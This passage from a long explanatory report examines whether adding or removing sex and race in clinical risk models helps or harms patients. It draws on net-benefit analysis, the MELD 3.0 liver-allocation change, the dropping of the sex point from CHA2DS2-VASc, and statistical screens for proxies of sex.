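These figures use the same scale as the invented example above illustrating Manski's argument, where including sex gained patients 50 per 10,000, or 25 times the gain for heart disease. The example exaggerates the gain because it places everyone within two percentage points of the threshold and gives the models no other inputs. But even a gain of 2 per 10,000 across 100 million adults would equal 20,000 people correctly treated with no offsetting harm.

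Race mattered much more when treatment was scarce. If there were only enough statins for people with a heart disease risk above 12%, roughly the riskiest quarter, using race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from about 533. A threshold set by supply can be far above the risk at which treatment starts to do more good than harm, so a patient who wrongly misses out loses a lot. Scores used to ration treatment therefore need more careful checking than scores used to help patients decide whether to have a test.

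The arithmetic behind the small gains would apply equally to sex, because how much race or sex adds to a model depends on how far it moves the predicted risks and how many patients are close to the threshold. The results also depend on the models with race being right. Coots and colleagues warn that if label bias caused the apparent difference between groups, adding race could make the errors worse.

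A variable can also be useful because it makes up for poor data. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, researchers found that race can sometimes compensate for racial disparities in family history records. Sex might do the same where a question or a test works less well in women.

### A calculator that dropped race

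A model can change many decisions without changing the average result. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. At a risk of 2% or more, it recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The 2018 version asked whether the child was Black. The 2022 version replaced that question with ones about earlier infections and whether the fever had lasted 48 hours. Both versions put girls and uncircumcised boys in one category and circumcised boys in another, so the calculator still uses sex, but combines it with circumcision status, which affects the risk.

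Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the two versions. The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children fell from 44 percentage points to 14, which brought the new version much closer to equal opportunity. Estimated expected utility, the average value of the outcomes that follow from the recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only slightly, from 0.9504 to 0.9499, a difference that chance could explain.

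The overall rate of catheter use hardly changed, but about a quarter of the families would have received different advice. Among the 112 Black children, 27 gained a catheter recommendation and 7 lost one. Among the 180 others, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that a model can make fairer predictions without producing fairer outcomes. This is plausible, but their evidence that outcomes stayed the same is weak for three reasons. First, they valued outcomes by price, such as $900 for a basic emergency visit and about $4 for antibiotics, so a missed infection counted only as a second visit and a prescription, with nothing added for pain or kidney damage. Second, they calculated each version's expected utility from that version's own predicted risks, so a model that underestimates a child's risk also underestimates the harm of missing the infection. Net benefit avoids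 this problem because it counts the infections children actually had. Third, the new version added two questions as well as dropping race, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of race.

### Comparing the benefit to women and to men

Net benefit can show whether women do better under one model than another, but it cannot show whether women or men are better off. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in both groups, even though it does more harm in the group with more disease. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, solve this by adding the group's starting position to the formula:

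Subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit.

Here π is the share of the group that has or will develop the condition, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A score of 1 means that the condition does not burden the group, and a score of 0 means that everyone has it and nobody gets treatment.

Among the invented patients, women score 0.940 and men 0.970 without a model. If treatment prevents half the harm, the sex-aware model with a 5% threshold raises the women's score to about 0.945 and leaves the men's unchanged, which narrows the gap by about a sixth. The sex-blind model tests nobody, so the gap stays the same.

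Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on a diabetes prevention programme, using data from about 478,000 British volunteers and comparing ethnic groups. Without any programme, the score was 9,801 per 10,000 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. A model that included ethnicity raised both, to 9,808 and 9,435. The model without ethnicity helped Asian people less, by 32 points, because it underestimated their risk. Enrolling a random 5% of everyone also narrowed the gap, but by making both groups worse off, so the developer should look at the scores as well as the difference between them.

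In a second test, on lung cancer screening, including a measure of social deprivation made no meaningful difference, by contrast. The researchers also limited scans to 3% and then 1% of the population. Lowering the threshold for the most deprived fifth gave that group more benefit but reduced the total benefit very slightly, and someone still has to decide whether that trade-off is fair.

### When adding sex makes predictions worse for some patients

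Real models can violate Manski's assumption of accurate risks in ways that harm particular groups. The clearest example in *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) is a model that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding sex and age group cut the model's overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but it performed worse for two groups.

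| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

The harm amounts to about three more errors among the older women and one among the younger men. These errors were counted on the data used to fit the model. On patients held back for testing, the model with sex and age was wrong in 34.2% of cases, one percentage point more than the model without them. The example is better evidence that an apparent gain can vanish on new patients than that including sex harms older women in particular.

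Such errors often arise because a simple formula adds one fixed amount for sex and another for age, whatever the combination. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with 101 invented patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women are ill, while all 24 young women and all 27 older men are healthy. A model without sex or age does best by calling everyone healthy, and makes 50 errors. With both inputs, the best simple formula raises the predicted risk for being young and for being female. It wrongly calls all 24 young women ill but classifies everyone else correctly, so total errors fall to 24.

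They propose two "fair use" conditions for any model that asks for a personal characteristic. Both apply to every group:

- Rationality: the group's error rate is no higher than it would be under a model that does not use the characteristic.
- Envy-freeness: the group's error rate is no higher than it would be if its members were recorded as belonging to another group.

If a model meets both conditions, patients have no reason to hide or misreport their sex, as far as accuracy goes. Otherwise, some patients get worse predictions because they reported it truthfully.

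To test rationality, developers compare the sex-aware model's error rate in each group of the test set with that of the sex-blind model they have already fitted. To test envy-freeness, they rerun the sex-aware model on the women with their sex entered as male, and on the men with theirs entered as female, and check whether either group's error rate falls. Sex alone requires two tests of each kind. Combining sex with three age bands makes six groups, which require six tests of rationality and 30 of envy-freeness. With that many tests, some will fail by chance, so developers should require stronger evidence before counting any one result as a failure. A model that passes can still harm a small group, because the difference may not reach statistical significance.

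The developer also has to choose the right measure. Among the invented women with a 5% threshold, the sex-blind model makes 30 errors, all missed cases, and the sex-aware model makes 470, all unnecessary tests. The sex-aware model fails the rationality condition badly if the measure is error rate. It passes if the measure is net benefit, which rises from zero to 10.5 per 1,000 for women and stays at zero for men. It is also envy-free by net benefit, because women recorded as men would lose their tests, and men recorded as women would have a net benefit of about −21 per 1,000. Suriyakumar and colleagues allow for other measures, and net benefit is usually the better one for a model that guides tests or treatment.

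They fitted logistic regression models with simple adjustments for personal characteristics, the standard approach in medicine, to six clinical datasets. In four of the six, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate than it would have had without the adjustments. Adding sex and race to a model predicting deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury lowered the overall error by 1.4 points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 for men recorded as neither Black nor white. The model's error for the latter group would have been lower if they had reported any other race.

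The simplest remedy is to give the harmed groups the predictions of the model that does not use the characteristic. A formula with a separate term for each combination, such as young women, can also help. A developer with plenty of data can fit a model for each group, but this sometimes makes predictions worse. In one of the six datasets, separate models raised the error by about 10 points for patients over 30 with HIV. Separate models may also bring no improvement, even with ample data. *Sex-specific risk prediction models for aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* built separate models for women and men to predict a type of bleeding around the brain, and these models ranked patients no better than the existing single model.

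### How many patients the comparison needs

A developer may not have enough patients to tell whether adding sex to a model helps every group. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculated the smallest groups for which any test could be reliable. In the worst case, a developer who accepts a 25% chance of a wrong answer would need about 11,000 patients of each sex to tell whether adding sex lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point for both women and men.

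In the worst case, the two models disagree about every patient. If they disagree about only 5%, the general form of the same bound gives a minimum of about 550 patients of each sex. No method will work with fewer, and a developer who wants to be wrong less than a quarter of the time needs more. Each extra characteristic divides the patients further, so checking sex, age and pregnancy together requires far more data than checking sex alone.

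Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to 13,337 intensive care patients to test whether age and race improved predictions of who would stay longer than three days. Including them lowered the overall error by about 0.25 points but raised the error for younger non-white patients by about two points. For an improvement of 0.2 points, any test on this dataset would give the wrong answer at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

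When a developer cannot show a gain, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest not asking for the characteristic, especially if it is sensitive or costly to collect. This advice suits HIV status better than sex, which is already in nearly every record and which the developer needs to check the results for women and men. The link between sex and creatinine rests on much larger studies than one hospital could run, so failing to detect it in a small test set is a poor reason to drop sex from a kidney model. If earlier research gives no such support for including sex, and sex has no measurable effect on decisions, the developer can leave it out of the predictions and repeat the comparison when more records are available.

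## Two revised scores: sex added for liver transplants, removed for stroke risk

Developers rarely see what happens to patients after they add sex to a model or remove it. Recent revisions to two scores in daily use allow that comparison. In July 2023 the United States added points for female sex to MELD, which ranks people waiting for a liver transplant. In 2024 European cardiologists dropped the point for female sex from CHA2DS2-VASc, which guides the use of blood thinners in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes.

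### How creatinine understated illness in women

MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) runs from 6 to 40 and reflects a candidate's risk of dying within 90 days on the waiting list. Candidates with higher scores get priority for donated livers. The version in use until 2023 did not include sex and combined four blood results: bilirubin, a pigment that a failing liver clears poorly; INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots; sodium; and creatinine, included because kidney failure makes death from liver disease more likely.

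Women have less muscle than men on average, so a woman whose kidneys work as badly as a man's tends to have lower creatinine. Unlike the kidney equations, MELD did not adjust for this, so she got fewer points. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the old score could be too low for women by up to 2.4 points.

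Germany's experience suggests that this mattered. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* reports that women there received transplants at 0.89 times men's rate before the country adopted MELD and 0.77 times afterwards. By 2017 the gap amounted to as many as 731 transplants, about one in twelve. Height could explain the earlier gap, and it matters for the American results too.

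### The old formula and the new one

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American system, printed both formulas in OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022). In the old one, with ln for the natural logarithm and Na for sodium, the first step was:

M = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

If M was above 11, a second step adjusted it for sodium:

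Old score = M + 1.32 × (137 − Na) − 0.033 × M × (137 − Na)

The new version, MELD 3.0, adds sex and albumin, a protein that the liver makes:

New score = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − Na) − 0.24 × (137 − Na) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

Both formulas treat creatinine below 1.0 mg/dL as 1.0. The maximum creatinine value fell from 4.0 to 3.0, and patients on regular dialysis get that maximum.

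Suppose a woman and a man, both 55, are waiting for a liver. Each has a bilirubin of 3.0 mg/dL, an INR of 1.5, a sodium of 137 and an albumin of 3.0 g/dL. Their kidneys are equally impaired, with a filtration rate of about 39 by the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. Because she has less muscle, her creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL (133 µmol/L) and his is 1.9 (168 µmol/L).

| | Woman | Man | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
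| Old score | 19 | 21 | 2.3 |
| New score without the sex term | 20 | 22 | 2.4 |
| New score | 21 | 22 | 1.1 |

The other changes to the formula would have left the gap about as wide as before, because the new version gives creatinine more weight. The 1.33 points close a little over half of it, so the man still ranks above an equally ill woman.

Every woman also gets the same points, although the error they correct varies. If both of these patients were on dialysis, the formula would set both creatinine values to 3.0, leaving no gap to correct, but the woman would still get 1.33 points. A very muscular woman gets them too, while a man with little muscle gets none.

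The change was modest among real candidates. In a 2025 study listed by Stanford Health Care, Akabane, Imaoka and colleagues calculated both scores for people joining the waiting list. The new score was lower than the old by a median of 0.26 points for women and 0.86 for men, so the typical woman gained about 0.6 points relative to the typical man. Overall accuracy also changed little. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* gives a concordance statistic, which measures ranking much as the AUC does, of 0.869 for the new score and 0.862 for the old. However, 8.8% of the candidates who died while waiting in 2019 would have been in a higher category under the new score, and most of them were women.

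OPTN justified the points by saying that they make the score a better predictor of death and that they address women's historically low transplant rates. But by its own logic, a score that ranks people by urgency shouldn't compensate anyone for anything else. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ allocation, notes that some adjustments to MELD seem to contradict its original purpose as an objective measure of severity. Correcting for muscle mass fits that purpose, but compensating women for the difficulty of finding a small enough liver would need a separate argument.

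### Whose sex entry counts

OPTN renamed its "gender" field "birth sex" and added a separate field for the score, "Sex for Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation", based on the sex parameter for clinical use. The transplant team chooses male or female in consultation with the candidate, and OPTN suggests taking hormone treatment into account. All candidates who joined the list before turning 18 get the 1.33 points, including boys, because OPTN found no sex gap among adolescents.

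In *Reply*, a journal letter, Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) looked at 28,479 adults who registered between July 2023 and June 2025. The two entries differed for 96 of them. The researchers saw no sign that hospitals were using the field to gain an advantage. The 51 transgender women had a median score of 21 at listing, and 69% had received a transplant by the end of the study. The 45 transgender men had a median score of 16, and 49% had received a transplant. Duong and colleagues suggest that transgender men may be at a disadvantage under the new score. That is possible, but a 1.33-point term is far too small to explain a five-point difference, and with groups this small the difference in transplants could be chance.

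### Early gains in transplants

Kwong, Schladt and colleagues, in *Liver Transplant Rates Have Equalized between Males and Females with MELD 3.0*, compared the six months before and after the change. The transplant rate rose from 93 to 106 per 100 person-years of waiting for women and fell from 104 to 101 for men. Women's share of transplants rose from 38% to 41%. Removals from the list because candidates had died or become too sick for a transplant fell slightly, from 20.6 to 19.6 per 100 person-years for women and from 17.8 to 17.5 for men.

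The small fall among men is expected when donated livers are scarce, since giving points to one group moves others down the list. In the following months, a growing supply hid this effect. Hospitals began to use many more livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, helped by machines that pump fluid or blood through the organ outside the body. Plasencia (2025), in *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*, compared the full years before and after the change for OPTN. The rate rose from 78.7 to 112.0 for women and from 92.4 to 108.9 for men.

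Deaths are harder to interpret. AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024), a press release from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, reports that the share of newly listed patients who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1% for women and from 9.9% to 7.7% for men. Allison Kwong, who helped to develop MELD 3.0 and led the research, said that waiting-list mortality was now the same for both sexes. Plasencia's rates of removal for death or sickness do not show that, as they went from 19.5 to 20.6 per 100 person-years for women and from 16.9 to 17.2 for men.

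Much of the disagreement comes from the analyses using different denominators. Faster transplants shorten the time people spend waiting, so the rate per year of waiting can rise even when fewer people die. Plasencia's own counts show this. Among women on the list at any time during the year, the share who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 8.8% before the change to 7.7% after it. For men it fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, so the gap by this measure roughly halved. In 2024 women still had a higher death rate before transplant than men, at 15.0 against 12.4 per 100 patient-years, according to Kwong, Lake and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*.

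### Whether the gain lasted

Researchers disagree about what happened after MELD 3.0 took effect. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, followed 60,159 candidates from February 2020 to September 2024. They compared the change in women's chances with the change in men's to remove anything that affected both sexes equally, such as the growing supply of livers. Before the policy, women's odds of a transplant on a given day were 0.86 times men's. When it took effect, the change in women's odds was 1.36 times the change in men's. Three months later the figure was 1.18, and by the end of the study it was 0.81, which would mean that women had lost more than they gained.

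The fading is plausible, since the new score moved many women up the list at once and those with the highest scores would have received transplants first. The final figure is less convincing because it is a model's estimate at the edge of the data. It would put women's odds at about 0.7 times men's by September 2024, but the registry's rates for that year were almost equal, at 108.8 for women and 111.8 for men. Kimberly Brown, a liver specialist who discussed the study in HCPLive's *Liver Transplant Access in the MELD 3.0 Era* (2026), described the ratios as returning to their pre-policy levels.

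A multi-centre analysis suggests the opposite. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025), a summary from a Pittsburgh hospital group, reports that the chance of a transplant within 90 days of joining the list rose from 46.0% to 50.6% for women and from 51.7% to 53.8% for men, so the gap shrank from 5.7 points to 3.2. The gap may have narrowed further in the second half of the first year. The analysis left out candidates who had been granted extra points for conditions such as liver cancer, which MELD handles badly and which men have more often.

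Di Napoli and colleagues are the most pessimistic, concluding that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Survival on the list at 180 days went from 92.9% to 92.3% for women and from 93.9% to 92.8% for men, so the gap fell from about one percentage point to half a point while both groups did slightly worse. The comparison also mixes the two scores, because patients in the old-score group who joined the list after mid-January 2023 spent part of the 180 days under the new score. The paper describes its two enrolment periods as equal, but by its own dates they lasted about 320 and 420 days.

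On balance, women's access to transplants improved, by an amount that is still uncertain, and a smaller gap in deaths remains.

### Why the points could not fix body size

Because 61% of donors are male, many livers are too large for a small recipient, and surgeons decline them. Nancy Reau, the other specialist in the HCPLive discussion, pointed out that very small men face the same barrier. Extra points move a small woman up the list, so she gets more offers, but they don't change the size of the livers she is offered.

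Tanaka and colleagues found that women's rate of being among the first five candidates offered a liver rose by 25% relative to men's when the policy began. But when they adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between the sexes disappeared (odds ratio 1.01). The policy helped shorter women more than taller ones.

Plasencia's figures by body size make the same point without any modelling:

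| Candidates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Height 150 cm or less | 68.4 | 88.5 |
| Height 176 cm or more | 99.5 | 117.6 |
| Smallest body surface area | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Largest body surface area | 112.9 | 142.2 |

Transplant rates per 100 person-years rose for everyone, but candidates with the smallest body surface area received transplants at 61% of the rate of the largest both before and after the change. Adding sex alone to the liver score therefore did not narrow the gap by body size.

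According to Di Napoli and colleagues, the designers considered height but chose sex because they judged its effect to be larger and more consistent. Other researchers have proposed one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of candidates. Every transplant record includes height, and a height term would help short men as well as short women. It would not correct for the sex difference in creatinine, so it would have to be used with the sex term or a better measure of kidney function. Some teams have replaced creatinine with an estimated filtration rate, but the equation for that rate includes sex unless the laboratory measures something like cystatin C.

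### A point for being female in the stroke score

Blood thinners prevent most strokes caused by atrial fibrillation, but they can also cause serious bleeding. The CHA2DS2-VASc score helps doctors decide who should take them. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and age 65 to 74, and two points each for age 75 or older and for an earlier stroke or brief stroke-like attack. "Sc" stands for "sex category", which adds one point for women. The version without it is CHA2DS2-VA.

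The point for female sex came from studies of patients treated one or two decades ago. One pooled analysis of 17 studies found that women with atrial fibrillation had 1.31 times the stroke risk of men. Danish researchers later found the excess only in women with at least one other risk factor. Women under 65 with no other risk factors had no more strokes than similar men, but the score still gave them an extra point.

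Guidelines dealt with this by setting different thresholds. Under the 2023 American guideline and European guidance before 2024, doctors were to recommend blood thinners at two points for men and three for women, and to consider them at one point for men and two for women. The extra point and the higher threshold cancel out exactly. A 60-year-old woman whose only risk factor is high blood pressure scores 2 with the sex point and 1 without it. Either way, the advice is to consider treatment, as it is for a man with the same history.

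This is the main reason that removing the point made so little difference. On points alone, a doctor who had followed the guideline would give every patient the same advice as before. The change matters only where doctors had ignored the separate thresholds for men and women and treated anyone with at least two points. In GLORIA-AF, an international registry of patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, 14.5% of the women had exactly two points including the one for sex, so they would drop below a single cut-off of two. The share is much smaller among older patients. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* examined 3,370 people with an average age of 80, and only 3.2% of the women fell below two without the point for sex.

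### An excess risk that shrank

A sex effect can also go out of date. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* (Teppo, Lip and colleagues, 2024) used national Finnish records of 144,879 people who developed atrial fibrillation between 2007 and 2018. To measure the risk without treatment, the study followed each person for up to a year or until they started a blood thinner. During follow-up, 3,936 people had a stroke.

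To compare the scores, Teppo and colleagues sorted patients into groups with a predicted yearly risk below 1%, from 1% to 2%, and above 2%. They then calculated a net reclassification index, which is the net share of stroke patients whom the sex-free score moves to a higher group plus the net share of stroke-free patients whom it moves to a lower one. A negative result favours keeping sex in the score.

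The index favoured the score with the sex point in 2007–2008 (−0.118) but the sex-free score by 2017–2018 (+0.070). Over the same period, the difference in stroke risk between women and men largely disappeared. The practical gain from dropping sex was tiny, because the two scores' net benefit curves almost overlapped throughout, with the sex-free score slightly ahead at thresholds below 2% in the last few years.

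The patients also changed. The share who started a blood thinner during follow-up rose from 20% in the first two years to 68% in the last two. When most patients are treated, those who stay untreated are unusual, either because their doctors think their risk is low or because they are too frail for the drugs. Women and men may differ in how often each reason applies. Teppo and colleagues fairly argue that counting strokes per year of follow-up limits this problem, but it doesn't remove it.

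*Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* (Yoshimura, Providencia and colleagues, 2024) used British records of 126,428 untreated patients between 1998 and 2016. Women had more strokes than men only among people with two or more points from other factors, who should be offered treatment anyway. Dropping sex from the score improved the classification of lower-risk patients by 11% and worsened that of higher-risk patients by 7%, but the higher-risk patients stayed above the treatment threshold.

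### The European change and the evidence since

Australia and New Zealand adopted the sex-free score in 2018. The 2024 European guideline followed, recommending that doctors prescribe blood thinners at two points and consider them at one, regardless of the patient's sex. It argued that "the inclusion of gender complicates clinical practice" and leaves out people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones. It rated the supporting evidence at level C, the lowest grade, which here meant expert consensus. The 2023 American guideline kept the sex point and the separate thresholds for men and women, so American and European doctors now calculate different scores for women but mostly give the same advice.

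Three studies from 2025 tested the change, each on a large group of patients. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* (Lam, Romiti and colleagues) used GLORIA-AF. *Atrial fibrillation and female sex* (Romiti, Vitolo and colleagues) used a European cohort. *Stroke risk of females versus males in Asian patients with atrial fibrillation* (Chao and Chen) used Taiwan's national insurance records.

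| Study | Patients | Women's stroke risk relative to men's | Effect of dropping sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | 21,260, of whom 82% took blood thinners | 1.14, could be chance | AUC for strokes and other clots 0.637, against 0.632 with sex |
| Romiti and colleagues | 10,080 | 1.24 among treated patients (strokes and other clots), could be chance | AUC 0.603, against 0.605 with sex; reclassification worse (−0.088) |
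| Chao and Chen | 495,569, all untreated | 1.13 to 1.26, depending on the year | Reclassification worse by 7.5% to 11.3% |

The Taiwanese study is the strongest evidence against removing sex from the stroke score, because it is by far the largest and the excess of strokes among women persisted from 2000 to 2021. But that excess comes from comparing all women with all men. When Chao and Chen compared people with the same sex-free score, women with no points had 0.81 times men's stroke rate, and women with one point had 0.88 times. Women had higher stroke rates only at two points or more, by 4% to 11%. The extra point for being female can change the advice only for patients near the threshold, and among those with no points or one, it raised women's scores even though their risk was lower than men's.

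Dropping sex also made reclassification slightly worse in the European cohort, but Romiti and colleagues found no significant difference in net benefit. These results are compatible because a reclassification index counts every move between risk groups, including moves that leave the treatment decision unchanged.

A more troubling result comes from the 3,747 patients in GLORIA-AF who took no blood thinner. Among them, women had 1.86 times men's stroke risk after adjustment for the other factors in the score. The plausible range is wide, from 1.03 to 3.33, but these are the patients the score is meant to identify. The result conflicts with the far larger Finnish and British studies, and resolving the conflict would take another large group of untreated patients.

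### Women who have a stroke with a low score

*Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* (2025) calculates what 161 patients with atrial fibrillation at a German stroke unit would have scored before their strokes. With sex left out of the score, 11 of the 81 women but only one of the 80 men had a score of 0 or 1. Eight of those 11 women had moderate or severe strokes.

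The old European guideline did not firmly recommend treatment for any of these women, since eight scored 2 under the old system and three scored 1, yet the paper treats them as newly below the treatment threshold. The study also enrolled only people who had had a stroke, so it cannot show how many women with the same low scores never had one. Over five years, three of the six women who went home without a blood thinner had another stroke, compared with none of the five who took one. This supports treating women who have had a stroke, which both versions of the score already recommend because the stroke itself adds two points.

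A better argument for keeping the point is that doctors undertreat women. Women's odds of getting a blood thinner were 0.79 times men's in the European cohort and 0.90 times men's in GLORIA-AF, with younger women the least likely to get one. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review, lists undertreatment and women's higher risk among the original reasons for including sex. Teppo and colleagues describe the point as mostly a reminder that women with other risk factors are at higher risk. If doctors respond to a lower score by prescribing less, women could lose protection even though the recommended treatment is the same. Lam and colleagues say this remains to be seen. Prescription records from before and after 2024 would show whether it happened, and would test the change better than another comparison of AUCs.

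### What sex stood in for

In the liver score, sex stood in for muscle mass and some of the effect of body size. That explains why adding a fixed number of points for women helped on average but left out small men and did not shrink the gap between small and large candidates.

Nobody knows exactly what sex stood in for in the stroke score. Differences in prescribing blood thinners cannot directly explain women's earlier excess risk, because the Finnish and British comparisons covered only people who were not taking them. Teppo and colleagues suggest that doctors now detect atrial fibrillation earlier and manage other risks better. If women used to be diagnosed later, or had worse control of their blood pressure, the point for female sex would have reflected those differences, and its link to stroke would have weakened as care improved. Age could also explain part of the excess, since women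 with atrial fibrillation tend to be older than men. The score has only two age bands, so a woman of 88 and a man of 76 both get two points for age.

Under either explanation, the size of the sex effect would depend on where and when researchers measured it, which fits the Finnish and Taiwanese results. A developer who applied the 2007 female point in Finland today would overestimate women's risk, but it would also be wrong to assume that Finland's 2018 result holds in Taipei.

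## Removing sex and its proxies from the inputs

Removing the point for female sex from the stroke score barely changed doctors' advice, because guidelines had already offset it with a higher treatment threshold for women. Most models have no such offset, so removing sex from them can change who gets a test or a drug. Even so, *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a growing trend of removing demographic variables from clinical prediction models.

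### Deleting one field or everything that reveals it

The simplest form of removal, fairness through unawareness, deletes the sex field and keeps every other input. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call it "anti-classification" and point out that a decision maker can follow it and still discriminate. They cite literacy tests, which kept many Black Americans from voting until the 1960s without mentioning race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls unawareness "generally insufficient" because of such proxies. A stricter form of removal therefore deletes the proxies too.

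Deleting a single field can't remove sex from clinical notes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark that compares language models' triage advice with doctors' judgements, includes a version of each case without gender markers, which changes every pronoun to "they" and replaces gendered nouns with neutral ones. One sample case concerns a 47-year-old woman with invasive ductal carcinoma, a breast cancer, who asks about a side effect of her treatment. About 99 in 100 people with breast cancer are women, so the diagnosis still strongly suggests her sex after these changes. To hide it, a developer would also have to remove the diagnosis, which is relevant to her question.

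### How a proxy screen works

A proxy screen is a statistical check of whether an input reveals too much about a protected attribute. Many screens measure the average association, for example with a correlation, which is 0 when two variables have no linear relationship and 1 when they match perfectly. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) argues that averages miss an input that reveals the attribute for only a few people. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, designed an alternative with credit decisions in mind.

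Sharma's screen looks for the most revealing value of each input. For every value, or every band of values, it calculates the share of people who belong to the group in question. It flags the input as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the people in the data. B is the strength of evidence the developer requires, meaning how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. If half the patients are female and B is 19, the figure Sharma uses for illustration, T is 0.95.

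Suppose a dataset contains 500 women and 500 men, and 25 of the women are pregnant. All 25 people with a "yes" for pregnancy are women. The highest share is therefore 100%, and Sharma's screen removes pregnancy status. The correlation with sex is much less striking, because the other 475 women have the same "no" as the men:

(0.025 − 0.025 × 0.5) / (0.156 × 0.5) = 0.16.

To calculate the correlation between pregnancy status and female sex, take the share of patients who are both pregnant and female and subtract the share expected if the two were unrelated. Then divide the result by the product of the two variables' standard deviations. A team that removes inputs whose correlation with sex is 0.3 or more would keep pregnancy status.

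The table adds two common measurements, haemoglobin and height. The assumed mean haemoglobin is 134 g/L in women and 149 g/L in men, with a standard deviation of 11 g/L. The assumed mean height is 162 cm in women and 176 cm in men, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. For Sharma's screen, each measurement is divided into ten equal-sized bands.

| Input | Correlation with sex | Highest share of one sex at any value | Correlation screen | Sharma's screen |
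|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy status | 0.16 | 100% | Keeps | Removes |
| Haemoglobin | 0.56 | 94% | Removes | Keeps |
| Height | 0.71 | 99% | Removes | Removes |

The screens reach opposite verdicts on pregnancy and on haemoglobin, and neither takes any account of what the input tells a doctor.

Sharma found the same blind spot in 10,000 simulated records, where one person in 100 had a rare value. At the strongest setting, 92% of the people with that value belonged to the group, which made up a fifth of the records. Yet the value's correlation with group membership was only 0.19, and an AUC-based screen gave 0.51, barely above chance.

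A weakness of Sharma's screen is that small changes can reverse its result. With 20 bands instead of ten, the highest share for haemoglobin rises to 96% and the screen removes it. If two of the 25 pregnant patients are transgender men recorded as male, the share for pregnancy falls to 92% and the screen keeps it. Sharma advises developers to calculate a confidence interval, and in one demonstration compares its lower end with the threshold. For 25 women out of 25, the lower end is about 86%, so this version would also keep pregnancy status. It would remove pregnancy status only if there were at least 72 pregnancies, all in patients recorded as female.

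A screen that checks one input at a time can also miss inputs that together predict sex well. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs together, and use its AUC to measure proxy strength. In the invented data, haemoglobin alone predicts sex with an AUC of 0.83. Adding two more measurements that separate the sexes equally well, and vary independently of haemoglobin, would raise the AUC to 0.95. For chest X-rays the AUC is about 0.98, as an earlier section reported, so the image still reveals the patient's sex after a developer deletes the sex field.

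Sharma also proposes altering a proxy, as a middle course between keeping and deleting it. A second program shifts each person's value by an amount calculated from the other inputs, until the values no longer reveal the group. Sharma tried this on California income data, in which a low level of education partly revealed one racial category. Depending on the settings, altering the variable preserved between half and nine tenths of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. The method suits a credit score better than a blood test, because a clinician needs to know that the haemoglobin value in the model matches the one on the laboratory report. It is even less useful for pregnancy, because hiding the pregnancy would remove information needed for the prediction.

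### Why nearly every input is a partial proxy

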